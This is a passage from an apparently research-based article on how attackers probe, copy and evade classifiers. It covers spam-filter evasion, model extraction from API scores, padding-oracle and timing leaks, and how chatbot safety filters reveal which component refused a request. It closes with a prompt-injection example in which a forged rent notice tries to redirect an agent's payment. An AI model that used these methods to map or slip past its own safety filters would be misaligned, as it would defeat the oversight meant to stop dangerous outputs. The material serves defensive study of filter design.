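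For linear filters whose features can take any numerical value, Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can get past the filter at as close to the lowest possible cost as they like, using polynomially many queries. The lowest-cost change alters only the feature that lowers the score most per unit of cost. Suppose a message is 6 points over the threshold. Changing one feature lowers the score by 3 points per unit, and each unit costs 1. Changing another lowers it by 4 points per unit, and each unit costs 2. Getting to the threshold costs 2 with the first feature alone, 3 with the second alone, and more than 2 with any mix. Their method estimates the relative weight of every feature and then picks the best one.

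Words are harder to handle when the filter checks only whether they are present, because adding a good word twice doesn't help and the attacker may need many different ones. Even working out whether a particular word ever affects a verdict is NP-complete, which means no efficient general method is known. If all changes count equally, an attacker can still find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The method starts from the allowed message and keeps undoing unnecessary changes, or replacing two changes with one, until neither is possible. If a solution with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most helpful change would do more than the two least helpful changes in the current message combined, so the method could still make another replacement.

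The method did better than that in tests on the Hotmail filters. In the median run, it found a message within 17% of the lowest cost, and it was never more than 50% above it. With a list of 1,000 common words, the median attack took about 25,000 queries against naive Bayes and 10,000 against maximum entropy. These figures exclude the 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy in which the simulated spammer never found a word that changed the verdict.

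Both proofs assume conditions that favour the attacker. The attacker knows which features the filter uses and can build a message with any combination of them. The filter does not change, and it always gives the same verdict on the same input.

### Finding a way through without mapping the boundary

In *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) extended the result from linear filters, whose decision boundaries are flat, to filters with curved boundaries, provided that the inputs on one side form a convex region. They measured the attacker's changes in the same way, as a weighted sum of the changes to each feature.

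Suppose the blocked region is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the line between any two of its members. The inputs that differ from the attacker's ideal message by a total of C or less, summed across features, form a diamond around that message. The diamond has two corners for each feature, one where the attacker raises only that feature by C and one where they lower only that feature by C. If the filter blocks every corner, it must also block everything inside the diamond, so the attacker can rule out the whole diamond by testing only the corners, then try a larger C. If any corner gets through, the attacker tries a smaller C.

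With D features and L rounds of this search, the attacker needs at most 2 × D × L queries. If a filter has 1,000 features and the attacker initially knows the size of the smallest change that evades it only to within a factor of 1,000, ten rounds are enough to get within 1% of that size. That takes at most 20,000 queries. Estimating the entire boundary of a convex region can take exponentially many queries, according to *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, the longer version of the paper.

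The search is harder when the allowed region is the convex one, because the allowed input that least changes the attacker's message may lie between corners that the filter blocks. Nelson and colleagues gave a randomized method for this case that needs only polynomially many queries. Lowd later reported that some filters whose boundaries combine several flat ones can be vulnerable to similar attacks.

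The longer paper also shows that when the blocked region is convex, no method can guarantee finding a nearly optimal message that gets through unless it makes more queries than the filter has features. For a filter with 1,000 features, that means at least 1,001 queries. An attacker who doesn't need a guarantee may get lucky sooner, or settle for a clumsier message.

Hiding the threshold gives a company little protection against these attacks, because none of them uses the threshold's value or any score. An attacker who has found a message that the filter only just blocks knows where the boundary is at that point, without knowing the number the company assigned to it. Moving the threshold doesn't help much either if the filter is linear. The spammer has to find a new message near the boundary, but the same good words still work because their weights haven't changed.

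### How mail services responded

Retraining changes the filter's weights, and it was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. Their attacks had reduced the amount of spam the filters blocked by 63% to 99.9%. After they retrained the filters on examples of the attacks, the amount was within 1.5% of its original level. But the spammers in this test kept using the same word lists and couldn't query the retrained filters. In practice, the benefit lasts until spammers find new words, and Lowd and Meek could only "assume (and hope!)" that retraining would be faster than finding them.

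Hotmail tried to keep ahead of spammers by collecting fresh examples. Its first filter learned from the mail of 20 people and went many months without an update. By the time Heckerman and co-authors wrote their account, the service was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message they had received, and it could train a new filter from scratch in about an hour. Speed mattered because filters trained on recent spam did much better than those trained on mail only a few weeks old. Some techniques that had worked well on years of past mail stopped working within a week of deployment because spammers had adapted.

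Mail services also looked at features that were harder for spammers to fake, especially the sending computer's internet address. Services shared blocklists of addresses that had sent spam and refused mail from those addresses. Spammers responded by renting computers that other criminals had infected, in one case for $3 per machine per month, or by sending tens of millions of messages from one address in the hour or so before it was listed. Blocklists also blocked mail from honest senders who had inherited a listed address.

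A mail service can also keep its verdict from the sender by filing a message as spam instead of rejecting it. The recipient can still look for lost mail in the spam folder. Apache SpamAssassin's manual advises against deleting suspected spam automatically because users will complain. Graham-Cumming recommended denying spammers all feedback, including bounce messages, error codes and web bugs. But a spammer who can see a mailbox behind the filter, such as a test account, can still check whether the message reached the inbox.

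### Where chatbot filters differ

Anyone with a chatbot account is in the same position as a spammer with a test mailbox. A mail service can file spam without telling the sender because the sender and the reader are usually different people. A chatbot has to respond to the person who asked, so the company can't hide the filter's verdict this way and can only choose how much the response reveals.

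The mathematical results carry over less well to chatbot filters. Spammers could guess that filters used words as features and could add any word they liked. Anthropic's two-stage filter starts with a linear probe, but the probe's features are activations inside the model. An outsider can't see these or set them one by one, so the proofs for linear filters don't apply directly. A large neural classifier may also have no convex region on either side of its boundary. The query counts from the spam studies are therefore poor estimates of how many queries an attack on a chatbot's filter would take, and they could be too high or too low.

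Adding words is also riskier with a chatbot. A list of unrelated words at the end of a spam message does little harm to the sales pitch, because the reader can ignore it. The same list in a request to a chatbot may confuse the model or change its answer, and even if the request gets through, a filter that checks the answer can still block it.

Mistakes also have different consequences for the two kinds of filter. Dalvi and colleagues note that one spam message in an inbox hardly matters, while losing a legitimate message can be disastrous, so a spam filter should block only when it is fairly sure. A filter against weapons development has more reason to keep a wide safety margin, because one missed request could do great harm. Retraining is also less useful for a weapons filter. It can stop a spammer's trick, which has to keep working for millions of messages, but it comes too late if someone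 has already used a trick once to get a dangerous answer.

Retraining also depends on finding out what the filter missed. People who get spam in their inbox can recognise and report it, and Hotmail turned their labels into training data every day. When a chatbot gives a dangerous answer, the only person who sees it may be the attacker, who has no reason to report it.

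## What scores and labels reveal about the model behind them

In model extraction, the attacker wants a surrogate, a copy of the model itself, whereas Lowd and Meek's spammers wanted a message that would get through. The number of queries needed to build a surrogate depends heavily on whether the service returns a score or only a label, such as "spam" or "not spam".

### Solving for the weights

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) studied services that train models for customers and then answer queries about new inputs. Google's, Amazon's, Microsoft's and BigML's services all returned a precise probability with each label.

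The easiest target was logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs, plus a constant b, into a probability with the same formula as Anthropic's linear probe:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + b

Inverting the formula gives z = ln(p/(1 − p)). An attacker who knows the inputs and sees p can calculate z, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. A model with d inputs has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them all if no equation can be derived from the others.

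Suppose a spam filter uses two inputs, the number of links in a message (x₁) and the number of earlier messages between the sender and the recipient (x₂). The numbers in this example are invented.

- A message with no links and no earlier contact gets a spam probability of 26.9%. That makes z = −1, so b = −1.
- A message with one link and no earlier contact gets 73.1%, or z = 1. Since w₁ + b = 1, w₁ = 2.
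- A message with no links and one earlier contact gets 11.9%, or z = −2. Since w₂ + b = −2, w₂ = −1.

The attacker now has the whole model. For a message with three links and two earlier contacts, z = 6 − 2 − 1 = 3, so the filter will give it a spam probability of 95.3%. None of the three queries had to be near the decision boundary, and the attacker could have sent them all at once.

The equations don't include the threshold, so the attacker has to find out separately that the filter blocks at, say, 80%. This is now easy to do by bisection, because the attacker can calculate any message's score before sending it.

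### What it took on commercial services

In tests on their own computers, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and 113 at most, to copy a logistic regression model with two classes. They then attacked models they had trained in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML. At Amazon, they needed 650 queries to copy a model that recognised handwritten digits and 1,485 to copy one that predicted people's income, because for the second they first had to work out how Amazon converted the raw inputs. At Amazon's prices, the attacks cost 7 and 15 cents, and both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

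BigML's models were decision trees, which put an input through a series of tests, such as whether its size is over 40. All inputs that end up on the same branch get the same probability, so an attacker can use it to identify the branch but not to solve for weights. Tramèr and colleagues changed one feature of an input at a time and used bisection to find the value at which the probability changed. This recovered the tree's thresholds, using 1,150 queries for one model and 4,013 for another.

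The attack on trees used the probability only to tell branches apart, so any other response that varied from branch to branch would have worked as well.

### Rounding and withholding the scores

BigML reported probabilities to five decimal places. That allows about 100,000 different values, so one response can carry up to nearly 17 bits, compared with at most 1 bit for a yes-or-no label. Rounding reduces this amount, but it has to be coarse to hinder an attacker much. In the spam example, an attacker who sees scores rounded to two decimal places recovers weights of 1.99 and −1.00 instead of 2 and −1. Rounding to one decimal place gives 1.69 and −1.35, a much worse copy.

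Tramèr and colleagues found much the same with logistic regression models with several classes. Rounding the scores to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack that used only labels. Decision trees were easier to protect, since rounding can make two branches look identical to the attacker. For most of the classification trees, rounding to three or four places severely weakened the attack.

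The researchers also tested what happened when the service returned only labels. In their main method, they trained a copy on random inputs and the service's labels, queried the service on the inputs the copy was least certain about, and retrained the copy. The table gives the average number of queries per model and, in brackets, how often the copy agreed with the original on test data.

| Model | With probabilities | With labels only |
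|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 (100%) | 827 (over 99%) |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 (100%) | 26,000 (over 99.9%) |
| Small neural network | 5,410 (over 99.9%) | 108,200 (99.2%) |

When the probabilities were withheld, attackers needed roughly 20 to 100 times as many queries to copy a model, and the copies were slightly worse. For neural networks, choosing queries adaptively gave little advantage over random ones at the query numbers tested. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that copying a neural network from its labels would cost a customer less than paying for predictions, but they noted that someone trying to evade a security system may have a stronger incentive to copy it.

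### The price of hiding scores from image attackers

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers measured how hiding scores affected the number of queries needed for another kind of attack, on image classifiers. These attacks sought adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person would still recognise them but the classifier would get them wrong. Later methods needed far fewer queries, so the counts are now mainly of historical interest.

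*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes attacks on one classifier under three conditions. Each attack had to make the classifier assign an image to a randomly chosen wrong class.

| What the attacker could see | Median queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 11,550 | 99.2% |
| Top label and its probability | 49,624 | 93.6% |
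| Top label only | 2.7 million | 90% |

Hiding all the scores multiplied the number of queries by more than 200 but reduced the success rate by only 9 percentage points. In place of the scores, Ilyas and colleagues added random noise to an image many times and counted how often the classifier still gave the label they wanted, so each substitute score took many queries.

To illustrate the cost, the paper cited a commercial detector of explicit images that cost at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, the median attack would have cost about $22 if the attacker could see all the probabilities and about $6,500 if the attacker could see only labels.

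Other attacks followed the decision boundary. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the first effective label-only attack on large image classifiers. The attack starts with an image that the classifier already gets wrong and gradually makes it more like the original, undoing any change that makes the classifier get it right. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) presented a second method, which took about 71,000 queries on average to find a rough adversarial example and 237,000 to find one with less than half as much distortion. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) reduced the number of queries significantly, and *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) tested label-only attacks limited to fewer than 1,000 queries.

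These figures aren't directly comparable, because Ilyas and colleagues needed one particular wrong label, while any wrong label was enough for the 2018 attack with 71,000 queries. A filter that only answers or refuses is closer to the second case, because it has just one other response. Despite progress on label-only attacks, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) still describes them as often needing up to tens of thousands of very similar queries.

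All of these attacks rely on changing an image by tiny amounts without changing what it shows. Text cannot be changed in such small steps, because replacing even one word can change what a request means.

### Copying a network from its labels alone

Cryptographers have recently studied whether labels are enough to recover a neural network's weights. They treat the network like a cipher, with the weights as the secret key.

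Most of this work concerns ReLU networks, in which each neuron outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The decision boundary of such a network consists of flat pieces that meet at bends, where a neuron switches on or off. An attacker who sees only labels can still locate the boundary and its bends. From several bends caused by the same neuron, the attacker can work out its weights, except for whether all their signs should be flipped, which takes a further step to determine. The attacker then repeats this for the next layer.

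The first label-only method, published in 2024, took exponential time. Later that year, Carlini and colleagues proposed a polynomial-time method in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*. But when they tested its sign-finding step on trained networks, they used a program with access to the network's internals, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

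Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, pointed out another difficulty. Some neurons are almost always on, so the attacker rarely sees them switch, and observing a switch gets exponentially harder in deeper networks. A single such neuron can stop the attack. They recover the missing weights from the next layer.

*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) later sped up one slow step of the attack by several orders of magnitude. A month after that, Ito, Miura and Todo carried out the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep ReLU networks in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026). The networks classified small images of digits or clothing and had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies gave the same label as the originals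 on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs.

The attack depends on four assumptions:

- The attacker knows how many layers and neurons the network has.
- The attacker can submit any list of real numbers as an input.
- The network calculates with high precision.
- The network is a plain ReLU network, with every neuron connected to all those in the next layer.

A chatbot's filter meets few of these conditions. Its users submit text, not arbitrary numbers, and the company needn't publish the filter's design. Language models also have a more complicated structure than the networks in these tests, and usually have millions or billions of weights. Still, the results show that small, label-only responses don't guarantee that a model stays secret.

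Even a copy that is built from labels alone and matches every label doesn't recover the original scores. Ito and colleagues note that multiplying all of a network's scores by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged.

### Agreeing with the original is not knowing its boundary

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which a copy gives the same response as the original. It differs from correctness, because a copy that fixed some of the original's mistakes would have lower fidelity. It depends on which inputs the researcher tests. Tramèr and colleagues measured it on data like the training data and on inputs drawn uniformly from everything the model could accept. The random inputs in the 2026 extraction were noise, so its 98% fidelity doesn't measure how often the copy would agree with the original on real pictures.

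High fidelity on ordinary traffic means little when a filter rarely blocks anything. Anthropic's two-stage filter refused 0.05% of requests, so a copy that never refused anything would agree with it 99.95% of the time and still be useless to an attacker.

A more serious copy can have the same problem. Suppose the original blocks requests that score 70 or more, the copy blocks them only from 75, and one request in 200 scores between the two thresholds. The copy's fidelity is 99.5%, but it is wrong about every request in that band. An attacker who used the copy to find requests that barely pass would tend to choose ones that the original blocks.

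Copies often match the original model less closely near the boundary, because most ordinary inputs are far from it and give little information about where it is. In label-only tests on models with several classes, Tramèr and colleagues found that copies agreed with the originals more often on ordinary test data than on random inputs. They suggested that the test data was, on average, far from the boundaries.

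Still, some attacks can succeed with a poor copy. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Papernot and others in which copies of image classifiers had only about 80% fidelity, yet adversarial examples made with them often fooled the originals. An attacker doesn't need to know exactly where a boundary is if the altered image ends up well beyond it. But Ilyas and colleagues note that such examples don't always fool the original, especially when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Fidelity alone is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a copy is. A better measure is how often requests that pass the copy also pass the original and still get the attacker what they wanted.

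### What moderation services return today

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used information about token probabilities from OpenAI's API to recover the final layer of two of the company's older language models for under $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

Moderation services, by contrast, exist to give out scores. An app developer sends text to the service, gets back an estimate of how harmful the text is, and decides what to do.

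OpenAI's *Moderation* documentation describes a free service that returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories. In its sample output, a frame from a war film scores about 0.86 for violence, which the service flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it doesn't. The response doesn't include the threshold behind each flag, which a user suggested adding in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*. A developer can still narrow it down by comparing scores with flags. But OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that policies based on particular scores may need recalibrating.

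Microsoft's service gives coarser results. According to Microsoft's *QuickStart*, Azure AI Content Safety rates text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, with a severity of 0, 2, 4 or 6 for each. Developers can ask for eight levels instead of four. Each response contains at most 8 bits of information with four levels, and at most 12 with eight.

Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes two scores for each category, one for the probability that the content is harmful and one for how severe the harm would be. Each score comes with a level from negligible to high. According to the documentation, scores are rounded to one decimal place, but its sample output shows eight, such as 0.95422274. These filters are off by default on newer Gemini models, and the service returns no ratings while they are off. Google's *Safety settings* describes a newer interface that responds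 to a blocked request with an error code and a general reason, such as "safety" or "jailbreak", but no score.

In all three cases, the ratings go to the developer, not directly to the person using the app. The developer also chooses the threshold. Google Cloud lets developers block content rated at or above low, medium or high, and Microsoft offers similar settings. OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy and to check them before showing an answer to a user. If a request scores 0.86, one developer might return the same refusal it gives for all blocked requests, while another might send the request to a human reviewer or show the user the score.

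An app may show its users only a label even though the service behind it returns precise scores to the developer. Hiding the scores protects the developer's own threshold better than it protects the scores, because an attacker can open a developer account with the same service and get the scores directly.

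## Leaks through error messages and response times

An app that hides its filter's scores may still leak information through the form and timing of its responses. Cryptographers have studied such leaks for more than twenty years. In the best-known case, servers revealed one fact about each message they rejected, which let attackers read encrypted text without learning the key.

### The padding oracle

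Many older encryption systems work on blocks of fixed length, often 8 bytes, and fill up the last block with padding. Under a common rule, n bytes of padding each have the value n, so the padding is 1, or 2 2, or 3 3 3, and so on. The server that decrypts the message checks the padding and then removes it. Serge Vaudenay's 2002 paper *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* showed what an attacker can do if the server's response reveals whether the padding was valid.

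In CBC, the type of encryption he studied, the server decrypts a block in two steps. It first runs the block through the cipher with the secret key to get an intermediate value for each byte. It then XORs each intermediate value with the corresponding byte of the previous encrypted block. XOR compares two bytes bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. It is reversible, so if a XOR b = c, then a = b XOR c. An attacker on the network can't do the first step, but they can control one input to the second by replacing the previous encrypted block.

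To read an intercepted block, the attacker starts with its last byte:

1. The attacker puts an invented block in front of the intercepted one and sends both to the server.
2. The server decrypts the intercepted block and checks its padding. The attacker keeps changing the last byte of the invented block until the server stops reporting bad padding. The decrypted text then almost certainly ends in 1. (It could also end in 2 2 or a longer padding, which a few more queries can rule out.)
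3. The attacker now knows that the intermediate value XOR the byte they tried equals 1, and can work out the intermediate value.
4. The attacker combines that value with the last byte of the real previous block, which they also intercepted, and gets the last byte of the original text.

Suppose the server accepts the padding when the attacker tries 52. The intermediate value is 52 XOR 1 = 53. If the real previous block ended in 84, the original byte is 53 XOR 84 = 97, the code for the letter "a". To find the next byte, the attacker sets the last byte of the invented block to 55, because 53 XOR 55 = 2, and tries values for the second-to-last byte until the text ends in 2 2.

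A byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker needs at most 256 guesses, and 128 on average. An 8-byte block takes about 1,024 guesses on average. Guessing the whole block at once would mean choosing among 256⁸ possibilities, or about 18 billion billion. Rescorla (2003), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory*, quotes and agrees with the security researcher Steven Bellovin, who compared the attack to a way of working out a building's master key. Both attacks test one position at a time, so the work grows in proportion to the secret's length instead of exponentially.

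Vaudenay found that a protocol for mobile phones sent its padding errors unencrypted, so anyone listening could use them. TLS, which protects most web traffic, was harder to attack because it encrypted its error messages and ended the session after each error. Another protocol, IPsec, discarded messages with bad padding and logged the error, but he expected that an attacker could still learn one bit of information from the server's inactivity or from the reaction of whoever read the log.

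### One message for every error

The obvious fix was to stop reporting which check had failed. TLS servers check a message's padding and then its message authentication code (MAC), a kind of checksum that shows whether anyone has altered the message. TLS 1.0 had a separate error for each check. The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2006), the official list of corrections to internet standards, includes one for TLS 1.1 that forbids servers from sending the padding error.

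By then researchers had already shown that a shared error message wasn't enough. OpenSSL's *Timing-based attacks on SSL/TLS with CBC encryption* (2003) explains that this widely used encryption library reported both errors the same way but responded faster to bad padding, because it then skipped the MAC check. Canvel, Hiltgen and colleagues measured the difference in *Password Interception in a SSL/TLS Channel* (2003), finding average response times of 21.57 milliseconds for bad padding and 23.63 for a bad MAC. They sent the longest messages the protocol allowed so that the MAC check would take as long as possible.

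Individual response times varied by almost as much as the difference between the two averages, so one measurement could mislead. Repeated measurements average out the variation. If d is the difference between the averages, σ the standard deviation of a single measurement and ε the acceptable chance of error, a sequential test needs on average about

n = (2σ²/d²) × ln((1 − ε)/ε)

measurements. With σ at 1.86 milliseconds and an error of 1%, that is between seven and eight. Because d is squared, a difference one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many measurements.

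Each failed guess ended the session, but the email program Canvel and colleagues tested logged in again automatically every few minutes and sent the same password each time. They calculated that 166 sessions, which took less than an hour in a typical setting, would give an even chance of finding an eight-letter password from a dictionary of 712,786 words.

OpenSSL fixed the leak by computing the MAC even when the padding was bad. A comment in the corrected code also warns programmers not to reveal the type of error elsewhere, because an attacker might see it in a log file.

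### Lucky Thirteen

The repair left a small problem when the padding is bad, because the server can't find the end of the message and so can't determine which bytes to compute the MAC on. The TLS standard recommended treating the message as if it had no padding. It noted that this left a "small timing channel", but one believed to be too small to exploit.

In 2013, AlFardan and Paterson's *Lucky Thirteen* exploited a timing difference in the MAC computation, which processes a message in 64-byte chunks. When the padding is good, the server removes it, and the slightly shorter message sometimes needs one chunk fewer. The server adds 13 bytes of header before the computation, which can make the lengths line up so that two bytes of correct padding save a chunk. This saves a few hundred processor cycles, well under a microsecond.

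With the basic attack, an attacker on the same local network needed about 8.4 million sessions to recover one block of text. AlFardan and Paterson estimated that about 8,200 sessions would be enough for each byte of a login cookie if malicious code in the victim's browser opened them. All the open-source implementations they examined were vulnerable to the attack or a variant of it. Paterson and two other researchers had earlier proved the encryption in TLS secure, but AlFardan and Paterson point out that the proof assumed attackers couldn't tell why a decryption had failed.

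Removing the timing difference took a lot of work. ImperialViolet's *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013), a blog post by the programmer Adam Langley, describes a version of OpenSSL's code that carries out the same instructions whatever the padding. When Langley sent an early version to AlFardan and Paterson, they found that it still took 18,020 cycles to reject messages with a lot of padding and 18,004 to reject those with little, because the time for one division depended on the numbers involved. Langley thought the gap was probably too small to exploit, but he removed it anyway because programmers had twice before thought they had solved the problem.

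Amazon tried to avoid some of this complexity in its own TLS software, s2n. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, s2n reduced the timing difference and waited a random time of up to 10 seconds after any error to mask what remained. By the formula above, detecting a one-microsecond difference despite that wait would take over 70 trillion measurements. But Albrecht and Paterson, in *Lucky Microseconds*, found in 2015 that the waits came in steps of roughly a microsecond, too coarse to hide smaller differences. Amazon switched to finer steps. A developer later described waiting 10 to 30 seconds after an error, in the IETF TLS mailing list thread *A closer look at ROBOT, BB Attacks, timing attacks in general*, and estimated that this would make a 10-microsecond leak hundreds of billions of times harder to exploit.

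Two responses with identical wording can still differ in ways an attacker can measure. The more lasting fix in TLS was a different kind of encryption that detects tampering first, so the server never checks an attacker's padding. AI companies can't copy that fix, because a filter's decision has to change what the user gets.

### What AI services give away

Chatbot users may be able to work out which component refused a request and at what stage, even if the company would rather hide it.

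*Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) used response times to work out the sequence of safety filters inside OpenAI's DALL·E image generators. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that outsiders can sometimes identify which of four open-source filters an AI service uses. *Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026) distinguished a filter's block from the model's own refusal with an average F1 score of 98%, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

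Researchers have reported several kinds of signal:

| Signal | What it may reveal | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Status codes and headers | Software other than the model produced the response | A block can also return the ordinary success code |
| Fixed refusal text | The same component refused each time | The model may use similar words |
| Response time | The filter stopped the request before the model wrote anything | Short answers are fast too, and busy servers are slow |
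| Point at which streaming stops | Roughly where in the answer the filter acted | The answer can differ from one run to the next |
| Change of model | The service used a fallback | The service may have switched models for other reasons |

Mindgard, a security company involved in Hackett and Garraghan's research, rates the first two signals as the most reliable in its summary, *Behind the Refusal* (2026). Timing helped but could cause false alarms, because an unprotected model also tends to answer malicious requests with short refusals.

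A filter's check often takes much less time than writing an answer. In tests of one commercial system, *Persona Guardrail* (2026), nine out of ten checks took less than 100 milliseconds. The slowest 1% took longer than that once the system was handling 30 requests a second, so a filter's response time also depends on how busy it is.

When a service streams an answer, displaying the text as the model writes it, the filter has to decide quickly. The filters tested in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision while the model continued to write, so the text visibly stops close to where the filter acted. The stopping point can reveal much more than a yes-or-no response. A 500-token answer can stop after any token, so the stopping point can carry up to about 9 bits of information, though in practice it carries less because some stopping points are far more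 likely than others.

*Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) measures how much harmful content a viewer sees before a filter stops a video. If harmful content begins in chunk ν and the filter acts at chunk τ, the exposure is the number of harmful frames in chunks ν to τ − 1. For example, if harm begins in chunk 5 and the filter acts at chunk 8, the viewer has seen the harmful frames in chunks 5, 6 and 7. The paper pairs this measure with the chance of interrupting a harmless video, since a filter could keep exposure at zero by stopping everything.

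Fable 5 shows users a notice when a fallback occurs. Removing the notice might not hide the change, because researchers have built tests to catch resellers that charge for one model and secretly supply a cheaper one. *KBF* (2026) detected all 155 substitutions in its main test and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. *API-TAIL* (2026) can detect a substitute that handles only a small share of requests, using only the text of the responses. But these tests rely on many responses together, and some use only harmless questions. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026), for example, uses requests for random numbers or strings, which a safety filter has no reason to flag. High accuracy in such a test doesn't mean that someone could tell which model answered a particular flagged request.

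### Who refused?

A chatbot's refusal may come from the filter or from the model, which learned in training to decline some requests. If the model refused, the filter in front of it had let the request through. An attacker who mistakes that refusal for a block puts the request on the wrong side of the filter's decision boundary, and a surrogate trained on such mistakes copies a mixture of the filter and the model.

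Published tests often don't separate the two either. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) used stored responses to count the refusals that came from the filter itself. The count was exact because the filter returned the same fixed text every time it blocked a request and never passed blocked requests to the model. The table shows the results for one filter in front of two models, with 100 requests in each test.

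| What the filter could read | Refusals by the filter | Refusals by the model | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that contained the harmful content | 0 | All | 0% |
| The request as the attacker had disguised it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last row can't occur in a real service, since an attacker doesn't supply the undisguised request. It came from how researchers set up the test, and several published testing tools use the same setup. In the more realistic middle row, someone who assumed every refusal was a filter block would be wrong more than half the time.

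In another comparison, two systems with different filters refused 100 and 91 of 100 harmful requests, so they looked about equally safe. The first system's filter produced 99 of its 100 refusals. The second system's filter produced none, because it couldn't read the part of the request that held the harmful content, and the model made all 91 refusals itself. With a model that seldom refused by itself, the filter that could read everything reduced the attack success rate from 60% to 2%, while two filters that could read only part of the request left it at 59% and 61%.

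Zhang, Guan and colleagues caution that the filter's share of refusals doesn't measure how much harm the filter prevented. A system can be safe even if its filter contributes nothing. But a company that counts only total refusals may not notice that its filter has stopped working until it pairs the filter with a model that refuses less often.

### What identical behaviour would take

A company that wants to hide where refusals come from would first have to give every refusal the same words, status code and headers, which means recognising the model's own refusals and replacing them. Even then, the underlying data can differ. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter for services that process encrypted requests without being able to read them. For each token of the response, the user's computer receives a number for every possible token and displays the one with the highest number. When the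 filter refuses, the user sees a standard refusal, but without further protection, the token the model would have written keeps a small value of 0.01, which would reveal the suppressed answer. The system adds random noise to hide these values.

Billing can also reveal whether the filter or the model refused a request. If a service charges for each token the model writes, a request that the filter blocked before the model ran costs less than one the model refused. To make the charges equal, the company has to either bill some customers for text the model never wrote or stop charging for the model's refusals.

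Logs are harder to make uniform, because the company needs accurate ones. Persona Guardrail records the decision, the rule it checked and the time taken for every interaction. The company can store these records, but it has to keep the details out of anything an attacker might see, such as a customer's usage page.

To equalize timing, a company has to make every refusal as slow as the slowest one. Suppose a filter blocks some requests after 0.1 seconds, the model takes 3 seconds to write its own refusals, and a second filter blocks some finished answers after 20 seconds. Every refusal would then have to take 20 seconds, including those caused by false positives. Random delays would be a poor substitute. In TLS, they only had to hide differences of microseconds, but here the differences can be seconds, so the delays would have to be very long.

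Hiding the point where streaming stops would also delay ordinary answers, because the company doesn't know in advance which ones the filter will stop and would have to hold back every answer until the last check was complete. At 30 tokens a second, a 600-token answer would appear all at once after 20 seconds, instead of starting to appear almost immediately. Holding back only the latest 60 tokens would reduce the wait to 2 seconds, but users would still see an answer break off if the filter acted later.

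Two-stage filters have a similar problem with requests they end up allowing. If the second check noticeably delayed the answer, users could tell which 5.5% of requests Anthropic's probe had found suspicious. The company could prevent this by running the second classifier on every request, about 18 times as often as now, or by delaying the other 94.5% of answers to match.

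## What tests on AI chatbots and agents have found

Making every refusal look the same has drawbacks, so it matters how much it would hinder an attacker. The most direct evidence comes from tests on AI agents, which are models that use software tools to do things such as send email or move money. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals with and without reasons, testing both against an attacker who reads every refusal.

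### An attacker who reads every rejection

The filter in these tests is a guardrail that approves or rejects each action or reply an agent proposes. After a rejection, the action doesn't happen, and the guardrail adds a message to the conversation record that the agent, the user and the attacker can all read. The attacker can't see the guardrail's instructions or private reasoning. In the main tests, the attacker can rewrite the user's messages and tool results before they reach the agent, but the guardrail has a protected copy of the user's original request.

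Even a guardrail that never explains itself gives this attacker one-bit feedback, because the attacker can see whether each action took effect.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The notice raises the rent by €100, from €1,100 to €1,200. An attacker has added a line telling the agent to send the rent to a different account from now on. The agent proposes to change both the amount and the account, and the guardrail rejects this. It could then give one of three messages:

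- A fixed message says only that the request can't be completed as it is. The attack fails, but the agent also gives up on the rent increase.
- An explanation of the rule says that the recipient of a regular payment must appear in at least two transaction records, and that the new account appears only in the notice. The agent looks for a second record, and the attacker forges one.
- A message based on the user's own request says which account the last rent payment went to, and that the user asked to change the amount, not the recipient. The agent corrects the payment, and the attacker learns of no condition they could meet by making something up.

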